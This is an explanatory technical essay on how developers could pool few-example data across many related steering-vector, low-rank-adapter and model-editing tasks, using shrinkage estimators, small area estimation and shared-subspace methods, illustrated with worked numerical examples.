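# Pooling Information Across Related Steering, Adapter and Editing Tasks When Each Has Few Examples

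## Many behavior changes, few examples of each

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually want to change how a trained model behaves, for example so that it agrees less readily with users who are wrong, keeps to a house style, or stops repeating an outdated fact. An *intervention* is a change made for this purpose, either to the model's weights or to the numbers it computes while it runs.

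A developer can often collect hundreds or thousands of examples of a single behavior change, but one who wants two hundred changes may have only ten examples of each. A *task* here means one target behavior, fact or user, together with its small set of examples. If the tasks are similar, the examples for one may carry some information about the others, and statisticians have methods for pooling that information. How much pooling could help depends on which intervention the developer wants to fit.

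### What each intervention changes

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model's working state for a token is a list of numbers called the *activation*, written *h*. The length of this list is the model's width, which is 4,096 for Llama 2 7B, a model Meta released in 2023.

A *steering vector* is a second list of the same length, *v*. The developer adds it to the activation at a chosen layer, so later layers receive *h + v* instead of *h*. The weights don't change. Multiplying *v* by a larger number strengthens the effect, and a negative number pushes in the opposite direction.

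The vector has to come from somewhere. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took it from a single pair of prompts, one expressing a property such as love and the other its opposite, by subtracting one activation from the other. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many such *contrastive pairs*. Each of their pairs is one multiple-choice question written out twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows the behavior and once ending in the other letter. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The result is a *difference-of-means vector*:

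*v* = the average, over all pairs, of (*h* with the behavior − *h* without it)

Subtracting one version from the other cancels whatever they share, so the difference should be mostly the behavior, plus noise. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. Their results varied by behavior. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78 on 50 test questions. Adding the sycophancy vector was meant to raise the average probability of the sycophantic answer but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

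A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, changes a model's weights. Much of what a layer does is multiply an activation by a weight matrix *W*. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaced *W* with *W + BA*, where *A* is a short, wide matrix with *r* rows and *B* is a tall, thin one with *r* columns. *A* computes *r* numbers from the activation, and each number scales one column of *B*, which is added to the layer's output. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, and *B* starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. The number *r* is the rank. In GPT-3, where a full matrix has rank 12,288, *LoRA* found that a rank of one or two could be enough. As the rank rises, the adapter can express nearly anything that full retraining could.

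A *model edit* is meant to change one fact and leave the rest alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) uses the example of the Space Needle, which GPT reliably places in Seattle, and introduces a method called ROME. ROME treats a feed-forward layer as a memory that maps keys to values, and it writes one new association with a rank-one change to the layer's weights. A ROME edit therefore has the form *W + BA* with *r* = 1. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads many related changes over several layers (*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). Researchers judge edits by three tests (*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, 2026): reliability (the model gives the new answer), generality (it still does so when someone rephrases the question) and locality (answers to unrelated questions stay the same).

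### Counting parameters

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put these forms side by side and gave a parameter count for each. At width 4,096, for a single square weight matrix, their formulas give:

| Intervention | Formula | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | *h + v* | 4,096 |
| Rank-1 adapter | *W + BA*, *r* = 1 | 4,096 × 1 × 2 = 8,192 |
| Rank-8 adapter | *W + BA*, *r* = 8 | 4,096 × 8 × 2 = 65,536 |
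| Unrestricted change to the matrix | *W* + any matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 |

So the rank-8 adapter for one matrix has sixteen times as many parameters as the vector, and developers commonly adapt every matrix in every layer.

An adapter's extra parameters give it more *expressiveness*, meaning that it can produce a wider range of behavior changes. A steering vector is the same for every input, whereas an adapter adds *BAh*, which depends on the activation *h*. With rank one, *A* is a single row *a* and *B* a single column *b*, so the adapter adds *(a·h)b*, a steering vector *b* whose strength depends on how much of the pattern *a* is present in the activation. For example, a developer who wants the model to caution about dosage only when somebody asks about medicine could in principle use *a* to detect the medical question and *b* to produce the caution. A rank-8 adapter has eight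 such pairs of *a* and *b*.

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a student model to imitate a teacher in three ways: by retraining all its weights, with a LoRA, and with fixed vectors. When the teacher's outputs were close to the student's own, all three did about equally well. When the gap was wider, full retraining did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors. Fixed vectors also did badly in layers near the output. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved results at all four of the layers they tried there. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength didn't produce the improvement, which suggests that it came from varying the strength with the input.

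There is good evidence on the other side, though. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained one constant vector per layer on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks in 18 models. Mean accuracy was 0.746, against 0.745 for a rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the untouched models. They also took trained LoRAs apart and kept only the part of the change that was the same for every input. This constant part preserved 92% of the gain on simple transformations, such as copying the input, which the base model could already do. It preserved 74% where the model had to learn an arbitrary cipher or lookup table. (Even there, constant vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA.)

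Similarly, in image generators, steering vectors could reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning but fell short when fine-tuning taught a model a subject it couldn't draw, according to *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026). The extra parameters of a richer intervention seem to help mainly when the change is large or the content is new to the model. For many ordinary behaviors, a more expressive intervention may add little.

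### Why ten examples are too few

More expressive interventions have lower *data efficiency*, meaning they need more examples to reach a given quality on new inputs. Suppose a company wants 200 changes to the behavior of one model of width 4,096. Some of the behaviors are closely related, such as writing more formally, avoiding slang and using fewer exclamation marks. Others are conditional, like the caution about dosage, and a few resemble nothing else on the list. The company has ten contrastive pairs for each behavior.

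Even the steering vector is unreliable with only ten pairs. Each pair gives a difference vector, which is the true vector (the average over all the pairs that the company might have written) plus an error peculiar to that pair. The variation in these errors is the *within-task noise*. Averaging ten pairs divides the variance of the error by ten, but the remaining error adds up across 4,096 coordinates. In an invented case where a single pair's error has variance 1 in each coordinate, independently, the error in the average has a squared length of about 4,096/10, or 410. If the true vector has length 20, its squared length is 400, so the error is about as long as the true vector and the computed vector points about 45 degrees away from it. With 300 pairs, the squared error drops to about 14 and the angle to about 10 degrees. Real noise is less evenly spread, and an inaccurate vector can still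 steer the model if its errors lie in directions that don't affect the later layers.

The adapter has a different problem because too many adapters fit the examples. One activation from each of the twenty texts in the ten pairs gives twenty activations, which span at most 20 of the 4,096 dimensions. (Using every token gives more activations, but tokens from the same text are hardly independent evidence.) The examples constrain what *BA* does along those 20 directions, but what it does along the other 4,076 depends on the starting values and the optimizer. A new prompt will have components in those other directions, so an adapter can overfit, getting all ten pairs right and still misbehaving on the eleventh. A single vector is much less able to overfit because it must make the same change to every example.

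*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trains adapters that help a model describe its own internal vectors in words. An unrestricted adapter, with 4,096 times as many parameters as the simplest one, lowered its training loss to 0.64, but on new data it did no better than the simplest adapter, or did worse. The same unrestricted form worked on another collection of vectors, where about 200 dimensions held over 90% of the variation. How well an adapter generalizes therefore depends on how many directions the data vary in, as well as on its parameter count, and other tasks might help to reveal those directions.

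Two papers rate the data efficiency of LoRA adapters differently, but both can be right because they compare LoRA with different things. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) credit LoRA with better data efficiency than full fine-tuning. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) rates LoRA as not data-efficient and reports that activation editing methods often work with just 100 examples, which is still ten times what the company has.

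### How statisticians handle small samples

The American Community Survey reaches over 3 million households a year, which is plenty for estimating a national poverty rate. But many counties have so few respondents that the government can't publish one-year figures for them, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Uncovering Trends in Income and Poverty Using Model-Based Estimates* (2017). The Department of Education still needs yearly child poverty figures for every school district because it uses them to allocate federal money.

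Statisticians call this problem *small area estimation*. Pfeffermann (2013), in *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation*, points out that the name is slightly misleading, because "small" refers to the sample and an "area" can be any group, such as a type of industry. Pfeffermann distinguishes two basic estimates.

A *direct estimate* uses only the county's own respondents. It has no systematic error, but it is very noisy when there are few respondents. A *synthetic estimate* comes from a regression, fitted to all the counties, that predicts poverty from known facts about each county. The regression uses the whole national sample, so the estimate has little noise. But if a county departs from the general pattern, its synthetic estimate will be biased, and more respondents elsewhere won't correct it.

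The usual remedy is a weighted average of the direct estimate and the prediction. The Census Bureau computes one for 3,141 counties, using predictors that include tax returns and counts of people on food assistance. The noisier a county's direct estimate, the more weight the bureau gives the prediction, according to its *2010 - 2024 County-Level Estimation Details*. The Fay–Herriot model is the standard way to set these weights. The bureau's *FAQs* say the combined figures are more precise than either source alone. Pfeffermann warns that without good predictors, even the most elaborate model can be of little help.

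Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, describe the same choice in terms of pooling, using the example of a program for premature infants that ran at eight sites. *No pooling* estimates the program's effect at each site from that site's data alone. *Complete pooling* assumes the effect is the same at every site. *Partial pooling* pulls each site's estimate toward the overall one, more strongly when the site's own data are less certain. According to *Multi-time small-area estimation of oil and gas production capacities* (2024), no pooling tends to overfit and complete pooling tends to underfit.

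### Two hundred behaviors as two hundred counties

Each of the company's 200 behaviors corresponds to a county, and the behavior's ten contrastive pairs correspond to the county's few respondents. The difference-of-means vector from those ten pairs is a direct estimate. A synthetic estimate would be a vector predicted from something already known about the behavior, such as a written description. One way to make the prediction is with a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the parameters of an intervention.

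With no pooling, the company fits 200 interventions separately. If they are rank-8 adapters on one matrix, that means estimating about 13 million numbers from 2,000 pairs. With complete pooling, it fits one intervention to all 2,000 pairs, which is useless when the behaviors differ, because the result averages unrelated behaviors such as "avoid slang" and "warn about dosage". Partial pooling still fits a separate intervention for each behavior, but uses the other 1,990 pairs to help estimate it. How much this can help depends on the *between-task variance*, meaning how much the right intervention differs from one behavior to the next.

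The comparison with counties isn't perfect. A poverty rate is one number with a fixed meaning, but an intervention is thousands of numbers, and in an adapter the individual numbers don't have a fixed meaning. For example, doubling *B* and halving *A* leaves *BA* unchanged. Anyone who pools adapters therefore has to decide what they share, because averaging the *B* matrices of two separately trained adapters entry by entry may produce nonsense.

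Partial pooling might let the company fit an adapter, which is more expressive than a steering vector, from about as few examples as a vector needs. It would succeed if the adapter did as well with ten examples as it would with hundreds. Suppose that on new prompts an adapter fitted alone succeeds 60% of the time with ten pairs and 85% with 500, while a steering vector fitted from the same ten pairs succeeds 70% of the time. (These figures are also invented.) An adapter fitted from ten pairs, using information from the other 199 behaviors, would need to reach about 85%. If it reaches 70%, pooling has improved the adapter, but the company could have had the same result from the vector.

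The company needs each of its 200 behavior changes to work, so a good average across them isn't enough either. Small area estimation exists because governments similarly need a usable figure for each place. Pooling is most likely to harm the few changes that resemble nothing else on the list.

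## Statistical theory: shrinking many noisy estimates toward each other

Partial pooling moves each task's estimate toward the others, and a short calculation shows how far it should move. The calculation is easiest for a single number, such as one coordinate of a steering vector.

### How much weight a task's own examples deserve

Suppose each task has a true value μ for that coordinate, and these values follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean *M* and between-task variance *T*. Each example of a task gives μ plus normal noise with variance *S*. The task's direct estimate, *x*, is the average of its *n* examples and has variance *S/n* around μ. For now, assume the developer knows *M*, *T* and *S*.

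The partial-pooling estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = *w·x* + (1 − *w*)·*M*

Noise in *x* adds an error of *w*(*x* − μ), and the pull toward *M* adds an error of (1 − *w*)(*M* − μ). These two errors are independent, so squaring their sum and averaging over many tasks gives

expected squared error = *w*²·*S/n* + (1 − *w*)²·*T*

With no pooling, *w* is 1 and the error is *S/n*. With complete pooling, *w* is 0 and the error is *T*. The best weight lies in between, where the derivative 2*w·S/n* − 2(1 − *w*)·*T* equals zero:

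*w* = *T* / (*T* + *S/n*)

At this weight the error is *w·S/n*, so *w* is also the fraction of the unpooled error that remains after pooling. The book chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives the same weight from Bayes' rule. With normal data, no estimate has a lower average squared error than the one that uses this weight.

Here are the results for *T* = 1 and *S* = 4:

| Examples per task | Weight *w* | Error, no pooling | Error, complete pooling | Error, partial pooling |
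|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

With one example per task, a task's own average is so noisy that the developer would do better to use the overall mean instead. With four, no pooling and complete pooling do equally badly, and partial pooling halves the error. With forty, pooling makes little difference.

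The partial-pooling error can also be written as *S* / (*n* + *S/T*), so pooling has the same effect as *S/T* extra examples of the task itself. Here that is four extra examples, however many the task already has. For each of the company's 200 behaviors, the 1,990 pairs from the other behaviors are worth only four more pairs of its own under these assumptions. Adding more behaviors wouldn't help, because the other tasks only provide information about *M*, which we have already assumed is known. Pooling would help much more if the behaviors were more similar. If *T* were 0.1 instead of 1, it would be worth forty extra pairs.

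### Estimating the weight from the tasks

In practice, developers don't know *M* or *T*, but they can estimate both from the tasks. The mean of the task averages estimates *M*. The variance of the task averages is about *T* + *S/n*, because the true values differ and each average is noisy. Developers can estimate *S/n* from the scatter of examples within each task, then subtract it from the variance of the task averages to estimate *T*.

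The *James–Stein estimator* uses this idea. For *K* tasks, let *Q* be the sum of the squared distances between the task averages and their overall mean. The estimator moves each task average toward the overall mean by the fraction

1 − *w* = (*K* − 3)·(*S/n*) / *Q*

On average, this fraction equals (*S/n*) / (*T* + *S/n*), which is the ideal amount.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explained the formula as *empirical Bayes*. A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior distribution, which describes the values that are plausible before seeing any data. Here the prior is the normal distribution with mean *M* and variance *T*, and in empirical Bayes the statistician estimates it from the other tasks instead of assuming it.

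In 1961, James and Stein proved that with three or more tasks and a target fixed in advance, shrinking gives a lower total expected squared error than using each task's own average, whatever the true values are. (If the target is the overall mean, the proof needs at least four tasks.) The true values don't have to follow a normal distribution, and the tasks don't have to be related. When the noise variance is 1 and the target is zero, the expected total error equals *K* minus the expected value of (*K* − 2)²/*Q*, where *Q* is now the sum of the squared task averages. The subtracted term is always positive, but it is tiny when the true values lie far from the target, because *Q* is then very large. Pooling unrelated tasks this way therefore won't raise the expected total error, but it may reduce it too little to matter.

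When the true values do lie close together, the gain can be large. Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. The formula gave a player's own record a weight of only 0.21. It cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 (on a scale that equalizes the noise) and predicted better for 15 of the 18 players. For Roberto Clemente, who had been hitting .400, the formula predicted .290, and he went on to hit .346.

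Having to estimate the prior adds little error when there are many tasks. According to the chapter, if *T* equals *S/n*, the James–Stein error is 20% above the ideal for ten tasks, and the same formula gives 1% for 200. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) studied 17 Facebook experiments that each tested 3 to 72 versions of a message, such as a prompt to update an email address. It treated the measured results as the truth, simulated smaller experiments from them, and found that shrinkage gave nearly its full benefit with about ten versions.

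### Shrinking toward a prediction

So far every task has had the same number of examples and the same target. But the company may well have forty pairs for one behavior and five for another, and it knows what each behavior is.

Unequal sample sizes are easy to handle, because each task can have its own *n* in the formula for *w*. Efron and Morris did this for rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate, 29% above the rate expected from its age mix, had one of the noisiest measurements. Shrinkage lowered its estimate to 3.5% above the expected rate and its rank from first to twelfth. The city with the second-highest rate, at 21% above, had a much more precise measurement, and its estimate dropped only to 19%.

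To use what it knows about each behavior, the company can change the target. In the *Fay–Herriot model*, the synthetic estimate from a regression on known features takes the place of *M*:

estimate = *w·x* + (1 − *w*)·(prediction from the features)

In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the Census Bureau introduced a method that shrinks each estimate toward a regression prediction. They used it to estimate incomes in places with fewer than 1,000 people, and their estimates had a smaller average error than either the sample figures or the averages for the surrounding counties. The weight has the same form as before, but *T* is now the variance that the regression leaves unexplained.

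In the chapter's small example, doctors scored the kidney function of 157 healthy volunteers, and scores tended to fall with age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while the regression line gives −1.46 for that age. If the noise variance is 1, the James–Stein formula gives the volunteer's own score a weight of about 0.70, and the resulting estimate is about −0.45.

Good task features can reduce error more than many extra tasks would. Suppose that, in the numerical example, features explain three quarters of the between-task variance, so *T* falls from 1 to 0.25. With four examples per task, the error then drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and pooling helps as much as 16 extra examples per task would, instead of four. If a behavior's written description predicts its steering vector poorly, *T* stays near 1 and the error stays near 0.5.

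### Tasks that lie far from the rest

These are all average errors, which can hide harm to individual tasks. For a task whose true value lies three standard deviations from the mean, again with *T* = 1, *S* = 4 and four examples, the task's own average has an expected squared error of 1. Partial pooling reduces the part that comes from noise to 0.25, but it also pulls the estimate halfway to the mean, which is three units away. This adds 1.5² = 2.25, for a total of 2.5.

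Pooling lowers a task's error only if the squared distance between its true value and the mean is less than 2*T* + *S/n*. Here that limit is 3, so the true value must be within about 1.7 standard deviations of the mean. If the true values follow a normal distribution, about 17 of the company's 200 tasks fall outside that range, and pooling makes their estimates worse. Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon report similar results in the Facebook simulations, where average error fell by about 15% and estimates improved for between 85% and 90% of the message versions. The estimates that got worse tended to be those for extreme versions.

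The harm can be much greater when one task is far from the rest and the rest are close together. In a simulation in the chapter, nine of ten true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth is 4. James–Stein reduced the error for all nine but raised it for the tenth from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron and Morris note that a single task's error can rise to as much as *K*/4 times the error of its own average, which for 200 tasks would be a factor of 50. This happens when 199 tasks share the same true value and the last lies about √200, or 14, standard errors away. The formula then pulls that task about halfway toward the others, so its estimate misses by about seven standard errors, which makes its squared error about 50 times that of its own average.

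Simon and Simon (2013), in *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap*, simulated 1,000 tasks with noise of variance 1. The true mean was zero for 990 tasks and six for the other ten. James–Stein did very well on the 990 but shrank the ten far below their true value. The ten add so little to the overall spread that *T* is about 0.36 and *w* about 0.26, which shrinks an observed six to roughly 1.6. By the formulas above, the total squared error still falls from 1,000 to about 260, with the ten tasks accounting for about 190 of what remains. A developer who looked only at the total would see a large improvement and miss the harm to those ten.

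One remedy is to limit how far pooling can move an estimate. A *limited-translation estimator* follows James–Stein but stops once it has moved a set number of standard errors from the task's own average. Efron and Morris had earlier proposed rules like this as a compromise between pooling and not pooling. In the numerical example, a limit of one standard error reduces the outlying task's error from 2.5 to about 1.8. For tasks even farther out, the error levels off at 2 instead of continuing to grow. For the 18 baseball players, Efron and Morris calculated that such a limit reduces the worst possible error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 and keeps 80% of the error reduction from pooling.

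The limit makes estimates worse for tasks that only look unusual. Thurman Munson hit .178 in his first 45 at-bats of the season and .316 afterward. His slow start was bad luck, so pulling his estimate strongly toward the mean improved it, and limiting the pull made it less accurate. With ten examples, a developer can't easily tell whether a behavior is really unusual, like Clemente's hitting, or whether the examples happen to be unrepresentative, like Munson's early at-bats.

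The other remedy is *local shrinkage*, which lets the amount of pooling depend on how many other tasks have similar estimates. Simon and Simon describe a version based on Tweedie's formula. If the noise variance is 1, the best estimate for a task with average *x* is

*x* + (slope of the histogram at *x*) / (height of the histogram at *x*)

where the histogram is a smoothed one of all the task averages. In the simulation with ten sixes, the histogram has a tall peak at zero and a small bump at six. A task with an average of 2 sits on the falling side of the tall peak, so the slope is negative and the formula pulls the task back toward zero. At the top of the small bump the slope is zero, and a task with an average of six stays where it is.

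In another of their simulations, with 900 true means at zero and 100 at six, the best local method reduced the error to 4% of what it was without pooling. When all the true means came from one normal distribution with variance 1, the same method reduced it only to 53%. James–Stein should reduce it to about 50% in that case, so local shrinkage has no advantage when the tasks form a single cluster. Local shrinkage also needs enough tasks to estimate the shape of the histogram, which is feasible for single numbers but not for points in 4,096 dimensions.

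### From single numbers to whole vectors

The company's 200 difference-of-means vectors are 200 noisy estimates of means in 4,096 dimensions. The formula for *w* still applies if *T* and *S* are totals over all the coordinates, but the developer can now measure distances between tasks and pool each task mainly with nearby ones.

*Multi-Task Averaging* (Feldman, Gupta and Frigyik, 2011) chooses all the estimates together by minimizing the sum of two penalties. The first grows as an estimate moves away from its own task's examples. The second grows as two tasks' estimates move apart, and is multiplied by a number *a* that represents how similar the tasks are. Each estimate is then a weighted average of all the task averages. For two tasks whose true means differ by Δ, the best *a* is 2/Δ². If each task average has a noise variance of 1, this puts a weight of 1/(2 + Δ²) on the other task's average.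 That weight is one half when the true means are equal and one eleventh when they differ by 3.

But Δ is unknown in practice. In a simulation with five tasks, Feldman and colleagues found that using the true distances between tasks beat treating every pair as equally similar by more than 30%. When they instead used distances between the noisy averages, the result was almost always worse than treating every pair as equally similar. So when each task's estimate is a single number, it can be better to assume all tasks are equally similar than to estimate their similarities from the data.

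The question is much easier to answer when the vectors have many coordinates, as Blanchard, Fermanian and Marienwald (2024) show in *Estimation of Multiple Mean Vectors in High Dimension*. In the invented case from the previous section, each true vector has a squared length of 400, and the average of ten pairs has a squared error of about 410. If two behaviors have the same true vector, the squared distance between their estimates is about 820, all of it from noise. This noise is summed over 4,096 coordinates, and the fluctuations largely cancel, so the total is rarely more than about 40 away from 820. If the true vectors are at right angles to each other, the expected squared distance is about 1,620. The company could easily tell these two cases apart, even though each estimate points 45 degrees away from its true vector.

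The size of this advantage depends on the *effective dimension*, roughly the number of directions the noise spreads over. If the noise were concentrated in about 50 directions instead of 4,096, the squared distance would typically differ from its expected value by 160 or more. The company could still tell unrelated behaviors from identical ones, but could no longer make fine distinctions.

One of Blanchard and colleagues' methods uses this by averaging each task only with its *neighbors*. One task is a neighbor of another if the squared distance between their true means is at most τ times the squared error of the other task's own average. A task with no neighbors keeps its own average. With a great many neighbors, the method can guarantee cutting the error to τ/(1 + τ) of what it was, which is the formula for *w* with τ in place of *T* divided by *S/n*. If τ is 0.25, the best guaranteed fraction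 is 20%, and nine neighbors with equally noisy averages are enough to guarantee 27%.

Unlike James and Stein, Blanchard and colleagues bound the error of each task separately. The company wants this kind of guarantee but may have too few examples to get it. Blanchard and colleagues' second method chooses the weights directly instead of testing for neighbors, and for 200 tasks its theorem requires at least 18 examples per task. The theorem for the neighbor method requires far more, although its constants are deliberately loose. Either method may still work with ten pairs, but the theorems don't cover that case.

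*Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. If a developer shrinks a task's estimate toward the average of all the other tasks, a few distant tasks can pull that average away from the nearby ones. The formula then shrinks very little because the average is a poor target, so the nearby tasks contribute little. Jing and colleagues instead shrink toward one task at a time, in order of how useful each looks. They calculate the amount of shrinkage from the data, so they don't have to set examples aside for tuning. On real data, their method's error was 37.6% below that of fitting the task alone and 22.1% below that of the best competing method.

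Their method also gives more weight to tasks with precise estimates. This requires each task's covariance matrix, which describes how large the noise is in each coordinate and how it is correlated between coordinates. A covariance matrix estimated from ten pairs can capture noise in at most nine of the 4,096 directions. To use the method on steering vectors, the company would have to simplify the matrix heavily or assume that all the behaviors share the same one.

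### Shrinking toward zero only changes the length

Shrinkage formulas often use zero as the target. For a steering vector this is nearly pointless.

James–Stein can treat the thousands of coordinates in a single behavior's vector as its many tasks and shrink them all toward zero. This shortens the vector without changing its direction. In the invented case, the ideal weight is 400/(400 + 410), or about 0.49, which reduces the squared error from 410 to about 200 but leaves the vector 45 degrees away from the truth. Developers try several steering strengths and keep the one that works best, so someone who would have used the original vector at strength 1 will use the shrunken one at about strength 2 and get the same intervention.

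Shrinking an estimate toward a target other than zero changes its direction. So does shrinking it toward zero by different amounts in different directions, which is close to fitting each task inside a shared subspace. Suppose the behavior belongs to a group of closely related ones, such as the company's several kinds of formality. The group's mean vector has a squared length of 300, and the behavior's own distinct part, at right angles to it, has a squared length of 100. The behavior's own ten pairs alone give an estimate with a squared error of 410. If the company has enough related behaviors to know the group mean well, the best weight on those pairs is 100/(100 + 410), or about 0.2. This reduces the squared error to about 80 and the estimate's angle from the true vector from 45 degrees to about 27.

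No choice of steering strength could produce this gain. But the group mean alone, which uses no examples of this behavior, would be only 30 degrees off. Nearly all of the improvement comes from what the group has in common, and the estimate keeps just a fifth of what sets this behavior apart. If the company wants "avoid slang" and "use fewer exclamation marks" to do different things, this estimate might not be good enough, even though its squared error is as low as possible with this data.

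### Error in the vector and error in behavior

All of these results are about minimizing squared error in the vector, which counts errors equally in every direction, even those that hardly affect the later layers. An error of 10 in a coordinate with no effect on those layers would add 100 to the squared error without changing the steering, while an error of 1 in a coordinate that matters would add only 1 but make the steering worse.

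Jing and colleagues allow for this by measuring error with a matrix that gives some directions more weight than others. In linear regression, the right matrix turns error in the coefficients into error in the predictions. A developer could try something similar for steering by measuring how much the model's output changes when the activation moves a little in each direction. This would only be an approximation, because steering vectors are often long and a model's response to a long vector may not be proportional to its length.

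Even with perfect information from the other tasks, pooling also can't do better than the difference-of-means vector that unlimited pairs would give. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector, for example, came from hundreds of pairs and still failed to make the model more sycophantic. If noise wasn't the problem there, pooling with other behaviors wouldn't have fixed it.

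## Learning theory: fitting each task inside a shared subspace

Tasks can have a lot in common even when their average is useless. Suppose the company wants one steering vector that makes the model more formal and another that makes it more casual. The two vectors point in roughly opposite directions, so their mean is near zero, and shrinking either vector toward that mean would only shorten it. But both vectors lie along the same line. If the company knew that line, it could fit either behavior by estimating one number, the position along the line, instead of 4,096.

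With many behaviors, the line becomes a *subspace*, the set of all combinations of a small number *k* of directions. The company would learn the *k* directions from all 200 tasks, then use each task's own ten pairs only to estimate its *k* coefficients.

### When a subspace beats the task's own average

We assume for now that the company already knows the five right directions. The width is still 4,096, and the error in each pair still has variance 1 in every coordinate. The true vector now has a squared length of 100, with 90 inside the subspace and 10 outside it.

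As before, the direct estimate from *n* pairs has an expected squared error of 4,096/*n*. For the subspace estimate, the company projects the same average onto the five directions and discards the rest. Only the noise in those five directions survives, which adds 5/*n*. But the estimate also misses the part of the true vector outside the subspace, which adds 10 however many pairs there are:

direct estimate: 4,096/*n*

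subspace estimate: 5/*n* + 10

These are equal when *n* is 4,091/10, or about 409. With fewer pairs the subspace wins, and with more it loses.

To avoid losing, the company can also fit a *remainder*. It takes the discarded part of the average, multiplies it by the shrinkage weight from the previous section, which here is 10/(10 + 4,091/*n*), and adds it back. The company has to know the typical size of the remainder, but it can estimate that from the other tasks. The expected squared errors are:

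| Pairs for the task | Direct estimate | Subspace only | Subspace plus remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 410 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 41 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| 409 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 2.9 |

The formula *k/n* + (squared length outside the subspace) describes the trade-off between expressiveness and data efficiency. Each extra direction adds 1/*n* in noise and removes the squared length of the true vector along that direction. With ten pairs, a direction is worth including if it removes more than 0.1. With 1,000 pairs, that threshold drops to 0.001.

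With ten pairs, using the shared subspace reduces the angle between the estimated and true vectors from about 64 degrees to about 19. The part of the estimate outside the subspace gets a weight of only 0.024, so almost everything about the task that the five shared directions don't capture is lost.

The loss is worst for a behavior that has nothing in common with the others. If its whole vector lies outside the subspace, the subspace estimate has a squared error of about 100, compared with 410 for the direct estimate. A developer who chose by squared error would therefore pick the subspace estimate, which can't work because it contains only noise in five irrelevant directions. The direct estimate is 64 degrees from the true vector, so it at least points partly the right way.

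### Finding the subspace

In practice, the company has to learn the directions from the same noisy vectors. The simplest method is principal component analysis, which finds the five directions that account for most of the squared length of the 200 difference-of-means vectors.

Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, discuss how accurately anyone can do this when the true vectors lie exactly in a *k*-dimensional subspace and the noise is equal in every coordinate. They measure error by the sine of the largest angle between the true subspace and the estimated one. For *T* tasks with *n* pairs each in *d* dimensions, the best achievable error is, up to a constant,

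√(*d* / (*nTλ*)) + √(*d* / (*n*²*Tλ*²))

where *λ* is the strength of the weakest direction, meaning the average squared length that the tasks have along it. If the company's vectors divide their 90 evenly among five directions, *λ* is 18 and the first term dominates. Its square is 4,096/(10 × 200 × 18), or about 0.11, so the estimated subspace misses about 10 of the 90.

For a task with ten pairs, the total squared error is then about 21, compared with 410 for fitting the task alone. Roughly 10 comes from the part outside the true subspace, 10 from the imperfect estimate of the subspace, and 0.5 from noise in the coefficients. If the other tasks keep ten pairs each, a new task now needs about 200 pairs, instead of 409, before fitting it alone works as well as using the shared subspace. Doubling the number of tasks would roughly halve the error from estimating the subspace.

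This calculation depends on every direction being well represented. If only ten of the 200 tasks use some direction, its *λ* falls to 4.5 and the squared sine rises to almost one half. If only one task uses it, the formula gives a number above 1, so there is no guarantee of finding the direction. Cai and colleagues give an example in which all tasks but one share a direction and the last has its own. Adding more of the common tasks doesn't help to find the rare direction. Once there are more tasks than examples per task, it makes the search harder, because each new task adds noise but no signal along that direction. So a larger pool won't help the company with the few behaviors that are unlike any others on its list.

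Noise that is stronger in some directions than others causes a different problem, because principal component analysis can pick up those directions as if they were shared structure. In linear regression, Cai and colleagues show that some patterns of noise lead the method to the wrong subspace even with unlimited tasks. They correct this by rescaling the estimates so that the noise is equal in every direction, finding the subspace, and then undoing the rescaling. For steering vectors, this again requires the noise covariance, and even all 2,000 pairs together are too few to estimate it without assuming a simpler form for it.

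### When each example reveals only one number

A contrastive pair gives a noisy reading of all 4,096 coordinates of the steering vector. Developers usually train adapters on inputs and desired answers instead, which give much less information per example. The standard theoretical model for this is linear regression, where a task has a *d*-dimensional vector *β* and its answer to an input *x* is *β·x* plus noise, so each example provides a single noisy number that depends on *β*. Without pooling, the error on a task with *m* examples is about *d/m*.

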